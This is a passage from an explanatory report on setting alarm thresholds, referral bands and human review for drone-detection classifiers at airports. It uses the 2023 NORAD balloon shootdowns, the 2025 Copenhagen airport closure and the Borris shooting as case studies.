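The developer takes some labelled tracks that were not used in training, say 99, and records the score that the classifier gave to each track's true label. A low score means the classifier was badly wrong about that track. The developer sorts the scores from highest to lowest and uses the 95th, which might be 0.15, as the threshold. In service, the system keeps every label that scores at least 0.15. If a track scores 0.60 for drone, 0.35 for bird and 0.05 for aeroplane, the system gives it the set "drone or bird" and can refer the track to a person or wait for another reading.

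Conformal prediction works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce sets of possible labels that are too large to be helpful. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new tracks carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. Bird migration, a new model of drone, a smuggler who learns to make a drone's track resemble a gull's, or collecting all the labelled tracks on a single afternoon can violate this assumption.

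The guarantee is also an average over all tracks. If one track in 10,000 is a threat, the sets could leave out the correct label for every threat and still include it for more than 95% of tracks. To prevent this, the developer can calibrate each class separately, but a 95% guarantee for threats needs at least 19 labelled threats, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. Authorised drones need their own calibration group because the average could also hide frequent errors on them.

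The method can also limit false alarms directly. Suppose a developer collects 9,999 harmless tracks and sets the threshold at the highest threat score among them. If the next harmless track is exchangeable with these, it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher. This takes about a third of the 30,000 trials that the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the sets of tracks the developer might have collected. Any one set has about a 5% chance of producing a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 3 in 10,000.

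Conformal prediction doesn't automatically detect unfamiliar objects. If a classifier has only three labels, at least one must score a third or more, so with a cut-off of 0.15 the prediction set is never empty, and a party balloon might be confidently labelled "drone". An "unknown" label needs a separate test, such as how far the track's measurements lie from anything in the training data. The developer can set that test to reject only 1% of familiar objects, for example. The share of unfamiliar objects it catches depends on how different they look, and calibration on familiar objects can't guarantee that share.

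Labelling more tracks "unknown" can also make a false-alarm rate look better than it is. In the opening example, a system that moved 90 of its 100 daily false alarms to "unknown" could advertise a rate of 0.1%, though its staff would still have to investigate 100 harmless objects. A supplier should therefore publish the share of tracks labelled "unknown" beside the false-alarm rate, with separate figures for authorised drones.

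## Setting thresholds from the costs of error

A calibrated score gives the probability that a track is a threat, but an operator must decide how high that probability has to be before responding. Classification software often uses 0.5 by default. That default is probably wrong when one kind of error does more harm than the other, according to the scikit-learn software library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. Closing a runway over a party balloon does far less damage than letting an airliner hit a drone, so an airport should be willing to close a runway at a probability well below 0.5.

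### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the calibrated probability of a threat, C_FA the cost of a false alarm, and C_M the cost of a miss that the response would have prevented. If the operator responds, the object is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_M. Responding is cheaper when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

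p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

This is the two-label case of a general principle, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

Suppose a false closure costs $1 million and a miss costs $50 million (these figures, like the other costs in the examples below, are invented). The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. Costs of $2 million and $100 million would give the same threshold, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change the best decision, according to lecture slides from LMU, a university in Munich. So an airport that can't put a dollar figure on a miss can still use the rule if it can say how many false closures it would accept to prevent one miss.

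The rule depends on several assumptions. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* lists two. The probabilities must be the true ones, although in practice people use estimates, and each kind of error must cost the same in every case. The first assumption matters a great deal when threats are rare. Without the base-rate correction, a score of 0.9 could trigger a runway closure when the true probability is below the 2% threshold.

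The second assumption is easier to relax. A closure at midnight costs less than one at noon, so the airport can recalculate the threshold for each hour. It then has to estimate costs as well as probabilities for each case. Elkan (2001) described this problem in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* when announcing work with Bianca Zadrozny.

C_M should include only the harm that the response would prevent. If closing the runway prevented only half of the $50 million in harm on average, C_M would fall to $25 million and the threshold would rise to about 4%. If the response is to fire a missile, the missile costs the same whether or not the target is a threat, so its price should be added to C_FA and subtracted from C_M.

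### A ladder of responses

An operator can usually take several steps short of firing. The table lists the steps from mildest to most severe, and each row includes only the cost and benefit that its step adds to those above it.

| Response (invented costs) | Added cost if the object is harmless | Added harm prevented if it is a threat | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the track | $1 | $10,000 | 0.01% |
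| Point a camera | $20 | $40,000 | 0.05% |
| Call the aircraft | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| Close a runway | $1 million | $50 million | 2% |
| Fire | $2 billion | $500 million | 80% |

The $2 billion cost of a wrong shot is appropriate when the object, if harmless, would be an airliner. If a track has a 5% chance of being a threat, the operator should log it, point a camera at it, try the radio and close the runway, but hold fire. A single threshold for all these actions couldn't produce that response. If it were 2%, the operator would fire at some tracks that are 98% likely to be harmless, whereas a threshold of 80% would leave the runway open under a track that is 79% likely to be a threat.

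Counting only the added harm can change the threshold considerably. Suppose instead that a hostile drone would cause $500 million of damage if nobody acted, and that closing the runway would prevent $480 million of it. Firing would then prevent only the remaining $20 million, so the threshold for firing is 99%. An officer who credited the shot with preventing all $500 million would wrongly fire at 80%.

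The thresholds should rise from one step to the next. If a radio call took up $5,000 of controllers' time instead of $500, its threshold would be nearly 5%, higher than the threshold for closing the runway. The operator should then skip the radio call and recalculate the closure's figures against the camera alone.

### When to refer a case to a person

The camera and the radio call are valuable mostly because they provide information before the operator takes an expensive step. A human check is valuable for the same reason. C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to decide gives the edges of the referral band.

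Let p be the probability that a track is a threat, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed threat. Suppose a reviewer is always right and each check costs c. On average, responding without a check costs (1 − p) × C_FA and ignoring the track costs p × C_M. Referral has the lowest average cost when both amounts exceed c, which happens when p lies between c / C_M and 1 − c / C_FA.

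In the runway example, with c at $20,000, the lower edge is $20,000 / $50 million, or 0.04%. The upper edge is 1 − $20,000 / $1 million, or 98%, so the software decides alone only when it is almost certain. The band would disappear if a check cost more than about $980,000, which is the expected cost of deciding without one at the 2% threshold.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simpler version, in which both errors cost 1 and the band runs from c to 1 − c. The cost of a check can also vary by case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a track that takes a helicopter to identify can have a narrower band than one that takes a glance at a screen.

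Real reviewers make mistakes and take time. Suppose a reviewer dismisses a share m of real threats and confirms a share f of harmless tracks as threats, and harm worth d happens during the check if the track is a threat. The expected cost of referral becomes:

c + p × (m × C_M + d) + (1 − p) × f × C_FA

Comparing this with the costs of responding and of ignoring the track gives new edges.

| Reviewer in the runway example | Lower edge | Upper edge |
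|---|---|---|
| Always right, no delay | 0.04% | 98% |
| Wrong about 5% of threats and 5% of harmless tracks | 0.15% | 27% |
| Same errors, with $5 million of harm during the check | 0.16% | 11% |

If the reviewer has a small error rate, the upper edge of the band falls from 98% to 27%. Above 27%, a "harmless" verdict would still leave a chance of a threat of roughly 2% or more, which is enough to justify closing the runway. The airport would close it whatever the reviewer said, so it gains nothing by asking. Delay also lowers the upper edge, and the band disappears once about $44 million of the $50 million in harm would occur before the reviewer answered.

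The airport can instead pause flights during the check. If a ten-minute pause costs $200,000 when the object is harmless, and leaving the runway open costs $5 million when the object is a threat, pausing is better when the probability of a threat is above $0.2 million / $5.2 million, or about 4%, by the same threshold rule. Below that, the reviewer should check while flights continue.

Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities, which are impossible to know exactly in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). The 2020 paper eases this requirement somewhat, because the rule depends only on which side of a threshold a track's probability falls. If the upper threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

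An edge at 0.04% is still hard to check. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 7,500 tracks with scores near that edge, none of them a threat, to show that fewer than 0.04% of such tracks are threats. An alternative in the 2018 paper searches recorded cases for the two cut-offs with the lowest total cost, without using the probabilities. Another version also limits the share of cases that the system refers, which suits an airport with few reviewers. Both need enough recorded threats to count the misses.

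### Capping the false-alarm rate instead

An airport may prefer to set a maximum false-alarm rate and catch as many threats as it can within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who showed in 1933 how to do it.

Both approaches rank tracks by how much the evidence multiplies the starting odds of a threat. They differ in where they set the cut-off.

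Under the cost rule, the runway threshold of 1/51 means odds of 1 to 50. If one track in 10,000 is a threat, the evidence must multiply the starting odds by about 200 to reach that level. If an intelligence warning makes threats ten times as common, a factor of 20 is enough. Under Neyman–Pearson, the airport sets the cut-off so that only, say, one harmless track in 10,000 exceeds it, and the warning does not change the cut-off.

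With the Neyman–Pearson method, the airport doesn't have to estimate the base rate or the cost of a miss. It can estimate the false-alarm rate from harmless tracks, which are plentiful. A regulator can also check compliance without agreeing with the airport about what a crash would cost.

But a cap implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false closure, even if nobody states it. Suppose the cap of one in 10,000 puts the cut-off at a factor of 500. With starting odds of 1 to 9,999, the airport closes its runway when the odds of a threat reach about 1 to 20, as if a miss cost the same as 20 false closures. Managers who believe a miss costs as much as 50 false closures should loosen the cap.

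At a site with 10,000 tracks a day, a cap of one false closure per 10,000 tracks still allows about one a day. Limiting false closures to one a year would require a rate of about one in 3.65 million.

A reasonable compromise is to set the threshold from costs and then calculate how many false closures it would produce in a year. If the airport couldn't tolerate that many, its managers have probably underestimated the cost of a false closure, or the classifier isn't good enough to close runways.

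### Waiting for more readings, and standing down

Scores fluctuate as an object turns or passes behind a building. A persistence rule requires a high score in several recent readings, for example at least three of the last five, before the system responds.

Suppose a single reading wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects and catches 90% of threats. If errors are independent across readings, the three-of-five rule wrongly flags about one harmless object in 100,000 and catches 99% of threats. The rule is much less effective at preventing false alarms from a balloon that looks like a drone in every reading.

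The persistence rule also takes time. A radar that sweeps the sky every four seconds needs at least eight seconds to collect three readings, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 160 metres in that time. Like sending the case to a reviewer, waiting for another sweep is worthwhile if the new reading could change the decision and little harm will happen in the meantime. If the classifier already combines all of a track's readings into one calibrated probability, adding a persistence rule makes the system wait for readings that the probability already takes into account.

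An airport also has to decide when to end a response. If it closed the runway when the probability of a threat reached 2% and reopened it as soon as the probability fell below that, it could end up doing both every few minutes while the probability hovered around 2%. Engineers prevent this by setting a lower threshold for ending a response than for starting one.

The threat probability below which an airport reopens a runway should be lower than the one that justified closing it, because much of the cost of closing can't be recovered once flights have diverted. Only the cost of staying closed still counts against the risk of reopening. If ten more minutes of closure cost $200,000 and reopening under a real threat costs $50 million, the airport should reopen when the probability of a threat falls below 0.4%.

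A low threshold for reopening can keep an airport shut for a long time if nothing lowers the probability of a drone, as at Gatwick in 2018. Clear sensor scans can lower it. If a sensor would detect a drone 80% of the time, each clear scan divides the odds of a drone by five. Starting from a 20% probability, three independent clear scans would bring it down to about 0.2%, low enough to reopen.

### The radar change of February 2023

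On 4 February 2023, a US fighter shot down a large Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the continental United States. The joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) had adjusted its radars to show smaller and slower objects. US fighters then shot down three more objects, off Alaska on 10 February, over the Yukon in Canada on 11 February, and over Lake Huron on 12 February.

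The fullest account of the change is in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023), a transcript of a press briefing on the evening of the last shootdown. General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, said that radars use "velocity gates" to discard slow-moving clutter. He said NORAD had adjusted some of these gates and could also filter by altitude, but he did not give the old or new speed limits.

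According to openparliament.ca, Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier of NORAD later told Canadian parliamentarians that lowering the filter risked more false contacts, such as birds or windblown dust. He thought the change had probably made it possible to detect the later objects. Heightened alertness may have contributed too. Joe Biden said in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response* (2023) that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky.

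VanHerck could order a shot on his own authority only if an object committed a hostile act, such as firing a missile, or showed hostile intent, such as manoeuvring to attack. None of the three objects did, and he judged that none posed a military threat, so the decision went to political leaders. Biden approved the shots because of the danger to airliners and because nobody could rule out surveillance of sensitive sites.

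The fighters used the AIM-9X Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile. Low (2023), in *Meet the Sidewinder*, calculated a price of $439,000 each from a Pentagon request to buy 255 of them for $111.9 million. The first missile fired over Lake Huron missed and landed in the water (Copp, 2023, *Fox News reported a missile missed a UFO*), so the three objects took four missiles, which cost about $1.8 million at Low's price. The Air Force put the price at up to $500,000 each (South China Morning Post, *Cost to US military of shooting down 3 mystery flying objects*), for a total of up to $2 million. Neither total includes the fighters, tankers and radar aircraft, or the searches for debris.

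US intelligence thought the objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers, but nobody has publicly confirmed what any of them was.

| Where | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Alaska | Very little public evidence |
| Yukon | Possibly a hobby club's small balloon |
| Lake Huron | Possibly a weather balloon |

The best candidate for the Yukon object is K9YO-15, a silvery balloon 32 inches wide that cost less than $15, according to Scientific American's *Did the Pentagon Shoot Down a Harmless Ham Radio Balloon?*. A club near Chicago had launched it four months earlier with a 10-gram payload, and it was on its seventh trip around the world. The club lost contact with it near the Alaska-Yukon border on the day of the shootdown. MPR News (2023) reported that the club's members cautioned it was too soon to say a fighter had hit the balloon, and that they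 said their launches followed federal rules.

Canadian police collected debris from the shore of Lake Huron about three weeks after the shootdown there. The debris included a module from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment, according to CTV News' *Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron*, but a senior officer called its link to the shootdown "uncertain". The Canadian air force suggested in a report that the object might have been a weather balloon from a US National Weather Service station in Michigan, according to TWZ's *Details About Search For Mystery Object Shot Down Over Lake Huron Disclosed*. In May 2026 the Pentagon released infrared video of the shootdown without identifying the object, as FOX 2 Detroit's *Declassified UFO files* reported.

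Loosening the filter was probably sensible, since watching an extra track takes little effort. But a looser filter admits many more harmless objects, so the average track is less likely to be a threat. Scientific American reported that weather services launch nearly 1,000 balloons a day worldwide, and that three or four hobby balloons cross North America on a typical day. An unidentified object drifting with the wind was therefore weak evidence of another spy balloon, and more evidence was needed to justify firing.

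The price of the missile alone sets a minimum for the harm that would justify firing it. If an object had a 1% chance of being a threat, firing a $439,000 missile would be worthwhile only if a real threat would cause at least about $44 million of harm. At a 10% chance, the minimum would be about $4.4 million. Officials have not published any probabilities they used or indicated that they made such a calculation.

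In defence of the shootdowns, the danger to airliners did not depend on anyone's intentions, and the pilots could not tell how heavy the objects were. Human review worked poorly because the jets flew much faster than the objects, and F-15s sent to find one over Montana at dusk failed to locate it. The military also chose places where falling debris was unlikely to hurt anyone, which reduced the harm a mistake could do. These arguments are stronger for a large balloon with a heavy payload than for one carrying 10 grams.

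### Objections to pricing errors

If a miss could bring down an airliner, the rule may seem to require a response to almost every track. Suppose a crash would cost $10 billion and a false closure $1 million. The threshold would then be 0.01%. At a site where one track in 10,000 is a threat, an average track would be right at the threshold for closing the airport.

That calculation wrongly treats every miss as a crash. Most hostile drones near an airport will not hit an airliner, and most airliners that hit a small drone will probably land safely. If one missed threat in 200 would cause a $10 billion crash that closing the runway would have prevented, the expected cost of a miss is $50 million and the threshold returns to 2%. But the one-in-200 figure is invented, and there have been too few crashes to measure the real one. The threshold would be 0.2% if the figure were one in 20, and 17%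 if it were one in 2,000. Catastrophic risk therefore makes the threshold very uncertain, which is a reason to rely on cheap responses when the probability of a threat is low.

Governments put a dollar value on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, though some people object that lives and money have no common scale. The US Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million per death prevented. The threshold rule doesn't always need such a figure, because it depends only on the ratio of the costs. If a wrong shot would kill 0.4 people on average and a correct one would save 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

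This answers the practical difficulty but not the moral one. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent crew to save other people will reject the calculation whatever unit it uses. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about hijacked airliners.

A related problem is that operators must obey legal limits even when breaking them would lower expected costs. Suppose officers could prevent $500 million of harm by destroying a hostile drone, and a harmless one would cost $3,000 to replace. Under the cost rule, they would fire if the probability that a drone was hostile reached 0.0006%, which would allow them to destroy almost any drone nearby. US law requires a credible threat, and such a small probability surely doesn't establish one.

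Operators should therefore first rule out any response that would be unlawful on the evidence, then choose the least harmful of those that remain. They still have to judge probability, because an officer must decide whether the evidence amounts to a credible threat, and the statute gives no percentage. NORAD's rule on hostile acts and intent uses observable behaviour instead of percentages, but it requires every ambiguous object to be referred to political leaders.

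An attacker who learns a threshold can also stay just below it, for example by flying slowly enough for a radar's filter to discard the echo. Biden gave this risk as his reason for keeping the new rules on unidentified objects classified. Secrecy offers partial protection at best, since a patient attacker can send cheap drones and see which ones provoke a response. Examining a random sample of low-scoring tracks more closely would make the threshold harder to find and would catch some of the drones below it.

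Attackers can exploit a low threshold by causing false alarms on purpose. If the Yukon object was K9YO-15, a balloon that cost less than $15, the missile that shot it down cost about 29,000 times as much. An adversary could release hundreds of such balloons, so setting a sensible threshold for firing requires accounting for the missiles and flying hours that decoys would use up.

Secrecy also harms lawful operators, who can't avoid looking suspicious if they don't know what looks suspicious. The government can keep its radar settings secret and still publish what a balloonist should do to avoid being mistaken for a threat. Biden promised an accessible inventory of unmanned objects and updated launch rules alongside the classified criteria. An inventory would lower NORAD's estimate of the probability that a registered balloon is a threat without revealing the threshold to attackers, provided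 that they can't register balloons too.

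## Choosing which cases people review and what they check

A referral band selects the tracks that merit human review. The airport or military unit must still decide whether the review happens before or after the response, and what evidence the reviewer should check.

### Approval, veto and review afterwards

Approval before action means the system does not act until a person agrees. A veto means the system announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone stops it. Review afterwards means a person checks the decision once the system has acted, sometimes early enough to reverse it.

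Approval and veto differ most when nobody answers. If the reviewer is busy with another alarm, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that allows a veto fires. The choice therefore depends on whether a wrong response or no response would do more harm.

| Response | Time usually available | Review that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Log the track or point a camera | Seconds | Afterwards, on a sample |
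| Pause flights | A minute or less | Afterwards, within minutes, with power to lift the pause |
| Keep a runway closed | Minutes | Approval |
| Jam a drone or take over its controls | Up to a few minutes | Approval |
| Fire at an object that may have a crew | Longer, if the object isn't attacking | Approval |
| Fire at a missile heading for a staffed base | Seconds | Veto |

Reviewing a decision afterwards works for a pause in flights because a controller can lift the pause. It can't bring back a destroyed drone, so it is a poor safeguard on its own when the system uses force. A human veto over firing requires someone watching the screen and a warning long enough to read, and without both the result is the same as automatic firing.

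### When review takes longer than the time to act

Suppose a classifier raises 20 alarms in an airport's busiest hour and each takes a reviewer five minutes to check. That is 100 minutes of work, so two reviewers, with 120 minutes between them, are busy 83% of the time. A queue can still form because alarms don't arrive at even intervals, and a few close together are enough to start one.

Queueing theory gives the average wait if alarms arrive at random, checks vary in length but average five minutes, and the busy period lasts long enough for the queue to settle.

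| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Alarms that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 83% | 76% | 11 minutes |
| 3 | 56% | 30% | 1 minute |
| 4 | 42% | 10% | 13 seconds |

The wait with two reviewers would be about half as long if every check took exactly five minutes. It would be longer if alarms came in clusters, which is likely, since a single flock of birds or news report can set off many. Cutting the number of alarms shortens the wait as well as hiring does. At 10 alarms an hour, each alarm would wait only about a minute with two reviewers.

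Twenty alarms an hour is a realistic load during a drone scare. Danish police received more than 500 reports of possible drones in 24 hours, according to Reuters' *'Shining star in the sky' highlights Denmark's drone anxiety* (2025). That averages about 21 an hour, although the reports came from all over the country and were probably more frequent after dark.

Reviewers also have to finish before the drone arrives. A drone detected two kilometres away and flying at 20 metres a second arrives in 100 seconds, so a five-minute check would finish too late even if it started at once. Allowing five minutes would require detecting the drone six kilometres away. With two reviewers, the average time from alarm to answer is about 16 minutes, which would require detection almost 20 kilometres away. Few sensors can detect a small drone at that distance.

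The reviewer then either answers too late or agrees after a glance, and the organisation records the software's decision as a human one. This would comply with a legal duty of human oversight only on paper. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, makes such a brief check even less useful.

An organisation in this position can move urgent alarms to the front of the queue, or ask reviewers a narrower question. "Does anyone have permission to fly at this spot?" takes less time to answer than "Is this a threat?" If neither change gets the check done within 100 seconds, the organisation should use that time to take a step it can reverse, such as holding departures.

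### Teaching software when to ask

A reviewer with a camera may be excellent at judging tracks on a clear afternoon and close to useless in fog, but the simplest referral band is set as if the reviewer were equally good at judging every track. Learning to defer trains software to predict, case by case, whether a person would do better than the classifier.

Let r be 1 if the system refers a track and 0 if it decides alone, and let c be the cost of a check. Training looks for the classifier and the referral rule that together give the lowest average of:

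(1 − r) × cost of the software's error + r × (cost of the reviewer's error + c)

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed training the classifier together with the rule that decides which cases go to a reviewer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derived the best rule for when all errors are equally serious and review has no downside. Under that rule, the system refers a track when the reviewer's chance of being right about it is higher than the probability of the classifier's most likely label.

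When errors have different costs, the options can be compared by their average cost. Suppose again that a false runway closure costs $1 million, a missed threat $50 million and a check $20,000, and that flights can safely continue during the check. If a track has a 5% chance of being a threat, closing the runway without a check costs $950,000 on average, which is less than the cost of ignoring the track. On a clear day, the reviewer misjudges 2% of threats and 2% of harmless objects, so referral costs about $89,000 and is by far the cheapest option. In fog, the reviewer misjudges 30% of each and referral costs about $1.06 million, so the airport should close the runway without a check. A rule based only on the classifier's score would treat both cases the same way.

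Reviewers have limited hours, so the aim is to minimise total cost while keeping the total time spent on checks within those hours. One way is to raise c above the real cost of a check until the expected number of referrals fits. Suppose a second track, on the same clear day, has a 0.1% chance of being a threat. Ignoring it costs $50,000 on average and referring it costs about $41,000, so a check saves about $9,000, compared with $861,000 for the first track. Raising c to $30,000 removes the second track from the queue and keeps the first.

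Results from other fields are encouraging but modest. Alves and colleagues (*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, 2024) divided suspected fraud cases among teams of nine simulated analysts, each with a limited workload. Their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives they tested. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a deferral system called CoDoC on past records from British breast-cancer screening, where two specialists usually read each scan and others settle disagreements. Compared with that practice, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives for the same share of missed cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

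Neither result transfers easily to airspace. The fraud analysts were simulated, so their errors followed a pattern the researchers chose. In cancer screening, a later biopsy or follow-up scan can show who was right, but airports mostly lack an equivalent check. Software needs many past cases with known answers to learn when reviewers are reliable. An airport could create some by flying its own drones at unannounced times and adding the tracks to the reviewers' queue. The software should also refer a few tracks at random, or it will stop learning how reviewers perform on the kinds of track it no longer sends them.

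### What to check, and in what order

A reviewer who looks only at the picture the classifier scored is likely to repeat its mistakes. The best first checks take little effort and use information the classifier did not have.

Software can compare a track with transponder signals and filed flight plans within seconds, before a person sees the alarm. A match in position and height usually explains the track, but a match in direction alone does not, because an airliner at 2,000 metres and a drone at 100 metres can appear in the same part of the sky. A missing transponder signal or flight plan is not strong evidence of a threat, and many light aircraft file no plan.

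**Remote ID**, the identification signal that most drones in the US must broadcast, also gives the drone's position and the location of its pilot or take-off point. A receiver can pick it up at almost no cost per alarm. The check fails if the drone is out of range, is exempt, has its signal turned off or broadcasts a false identity. Even a genuine broadcast doesn't prove that the flight has permission. *Danish Investigation Finds No Proof Drones Caused Copenhagen Airport Shutdown* (McNabb, 2026) says that telling authorised flights from unauthorised ones remains among the industry's biggest challenges.

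A list of approved flights helps to fill that gap. The United States paper *Recommended Mitigation Efforts for Unmanned Aircraft System Threats at Airports* (2026), which draws on the Transportation Security Administration's experience, recommends "white-listing" authorised drones so that scarce staff aren't sent to stop an approved operator. It also suggests that building contracts require notice of drone flights. Such a list matters at Memphis airport, where FedEx has flown drones since 2023 to inspect aircraft and watch the perimeter fence. The list fails when it is out of date, and a listed drone may stray from its approved route.

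Calling air traffic control and other agencies takes minutes but can identify flights that broadcast nothing. It works only if someone answers who knows what their colleagues are flying. "We have no record of it" is weaker evidence that the aircraft isn't theirs than "we have nothing in the air". The caller should ask an open question, such as "What do you have flying near the north runway?", because "There's a hostile drone, is it yours?" invites a quick no. The US paper recommends that airports and nearby police forces agree on reporting procedures in advance. A call might have saved the drone at Fort Hancock, whose owner had given no notice of the flight.

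**A second type of sensor** costs more, and it tests the alarm only if it can fail in a different way from the first. Sofia Airport closed briefly on 7 March 2026 and diverted two flights after its monitoring system reported a drone, according to Fakti.bg's *Мъжът, който е снимал на летището в София, не е имал дрон* (2026). Unnamed sources at the interior ministry said a man had been filming with a drone. An association of aviation photographers said he had only been photographing aircraft and that the check on him found no drone. The association was defending one of its own hobbyists, but even if it was right, the sensor could have detected somebody else's drone. A camera or a radio receiver would have tested the alarm better than questioning a bystander.

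**Visual identification.** People find visual identification the most convincing check, and it often is in daylight at close range. The US paper suggests that airport police use the binoculars, night-vision goggles and thermal devices they already own. At night, an observer may see only lights, which don't show an object's size or distance. Reuters reported that Billund, Denmark's second-busiest airport, closed briefly on 26 September 2025 over what police later called "a shining star in the sky".

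Experts can also be too sure. In EBU Spotlight's *Drone sightings close Copenhagen and Oslo airports*, a German aviation expert said footage of an object with a flashing green light over Copenhagen airport showed "clearly a drone". Danish police also said it was a drone at the time, but nine months later they could no longer confirm this. Karsten Marrup, a major at Denmark's defence academy, told the broadcaster DR that at least some of the objects in supposed drone videos were aeroplanes, according to MTV Uutiset's *DR*.

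A reviewer can stop partway through the list if a transponder match brings the probability of a threat below the threshold for responding, because the remaining checks would only lengthen the queue.

### Copenhagen Airport, September 2025

On the evening of 22 September 2025, an employee at Copenhagen Airport reported two large drones, saying they were "not toys". Within minutes the airspace closed to everything except emergency landings. *The Drone That Wasn’t*, published by sUAS News, gives the fullest account of what she saw and summarises an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet.

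She described one object as square, about 1.5 metres across, with a propeller at each corner, like a robotic lawnmower. The other was smaller, white, round and faster. Both had bright white lights and could hover and then suddenly accelerate. She told investigators that she had never seen a real drone, only drones on television, in films and in the news.

Police interviewed her four times and had experts examine a colleague's phone video. According to sUAS News, they told her there had been no drones. They identified the large moving light in the video as a training aeroplane from Roskilde, a nearby airfield, that was cleared to fly in the area. The small zigzagging object was lens flare, a reflection inside the camera. When she watched the video again with the journalists, she agreed that it could easily show a small aircraft.

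As early as 25 September, DroneXL (2025) reported flight data showing that a training aircraft had passed over the airport twice that evening, about three minutes apart. The flight had clearance, so a call to air traffic control might have explained the large light within a minute or two. It isn't clear whether anyone compared the reported light with the training flight before the airport closed.

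The authorities then sent up a helicopter to look for the drones, and later that evening one of the employee's colleagues reported the helicopter as another drone. Anyone counting reports would have taken this one as confirmation. British police may have caused the same confusion with their own drones at Gatwick. A control room can avoid it by first checking whether any new sighting is one of its own aircraft, and by giving little weight to witnesses who already know what they are supposed to be looking for.

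The next day, police said a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport and seemed to be showing off, according to Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). They had decided not to shoot because of the passengers and aircraft below. If the target was actually the training aeroplane, that decision may also have protected anyone aboard it, which nobody realised at the time.

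The formal conclusion, in June 2026, was more cautious than what the police had reportedly told the witness. Chief Police Inspector Søren Thomassen said they could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity, and closed the case without a suspect, according to Reuters' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). He said in Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026) that some witness statements and isolated radar echoes still pointed to activity the police could not explain.

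The caution is reasonable because lens flare can explain a dot in a video but not something a person saw directly. If the employee saw a second object before her colleague started filming, the police explanation covers only half of her report. She may also have mixed the video into her memory after watching it, which is common among witnesses but hard to prove in her case.

Thomassen admitted that the police had not been clear enough about their doubts in September, according to EFE's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026). Forces across the country had received more than 7,000 reports within days and confirmed none. They said they had lacked suitable equipment, so their failure to confirm a report is weak evidence that no drone was there.

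Other officials still disagree about the wider wave of sightings. Denmark's Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen) reviewed almost 200 reports from its own units between 22 September and 6 October in its *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026). It concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that several of the sightings were drones, though some very probably were not and one might have been a glider. On 26 September, for example, thermal equipment backed up a sighting over an air base, and jamming had no visible effect. The conclusion covers only military sites, so it doesn't settle what happened at Copenhagen Airport.

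The same review explains part of the disagreement. At first the military had no strict way to judge the quality of reports and filed them all as "drone incident". It changed the heading to "air observation" on 29 September and began validating reports the next day. Reports had also risen when the military posted extra soldiers to watch the sky. Because nobody knew how many drones normally flew over the bases, they couldn't tell whether the increase came from more drones or more observers.

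### The shots at Borris

Soldiers at Borris, a training area in western Denmark, fired 43 rifle shots at a suspected drone on 28 September 2025. A Widerøe airliner was flying to Billund at about that time. Some witnesses and journalists allege that the soldiers mistook the airliner for a drone. The army now accepts that they fired while the airliner was passing but denies that they fired at it.

The unit was guarding Ukrainian trainees and had reason to be nervous. According to *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026), soldiers had reported a drone shining a light on a building from 30 metres above the camp a few nights earlier, and had fired nine shots at several more drones the following night.

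In its June 2026 summary, Forsvarskommandoen described a successful check. At about 20.05 someone saw a flying object, and staff looked at a flight-tracking service, which showed a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later soldiers saw a different object at 150 to 200 metres and fired at about 20.20. No relevant flight was near Borris by then, so the military thought it unlikely that anyone had fired at a crewed aircraft.

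The Danish broadcaster TV 2 found a message that contradicted that timeline. A local man had written at 20.09, "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". Flight data put the airliner over the area between 20.06 and 20.07, according to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). On 1 October 2026 the army's chief, Peter Boysen, moved the estimated time of the shots to between 20.06 and 20.08, based on a soldier's video and a telephone record. The army had reached the same estimate before November 2025 but then changed it to 20.20 without explaining why, B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) reported.

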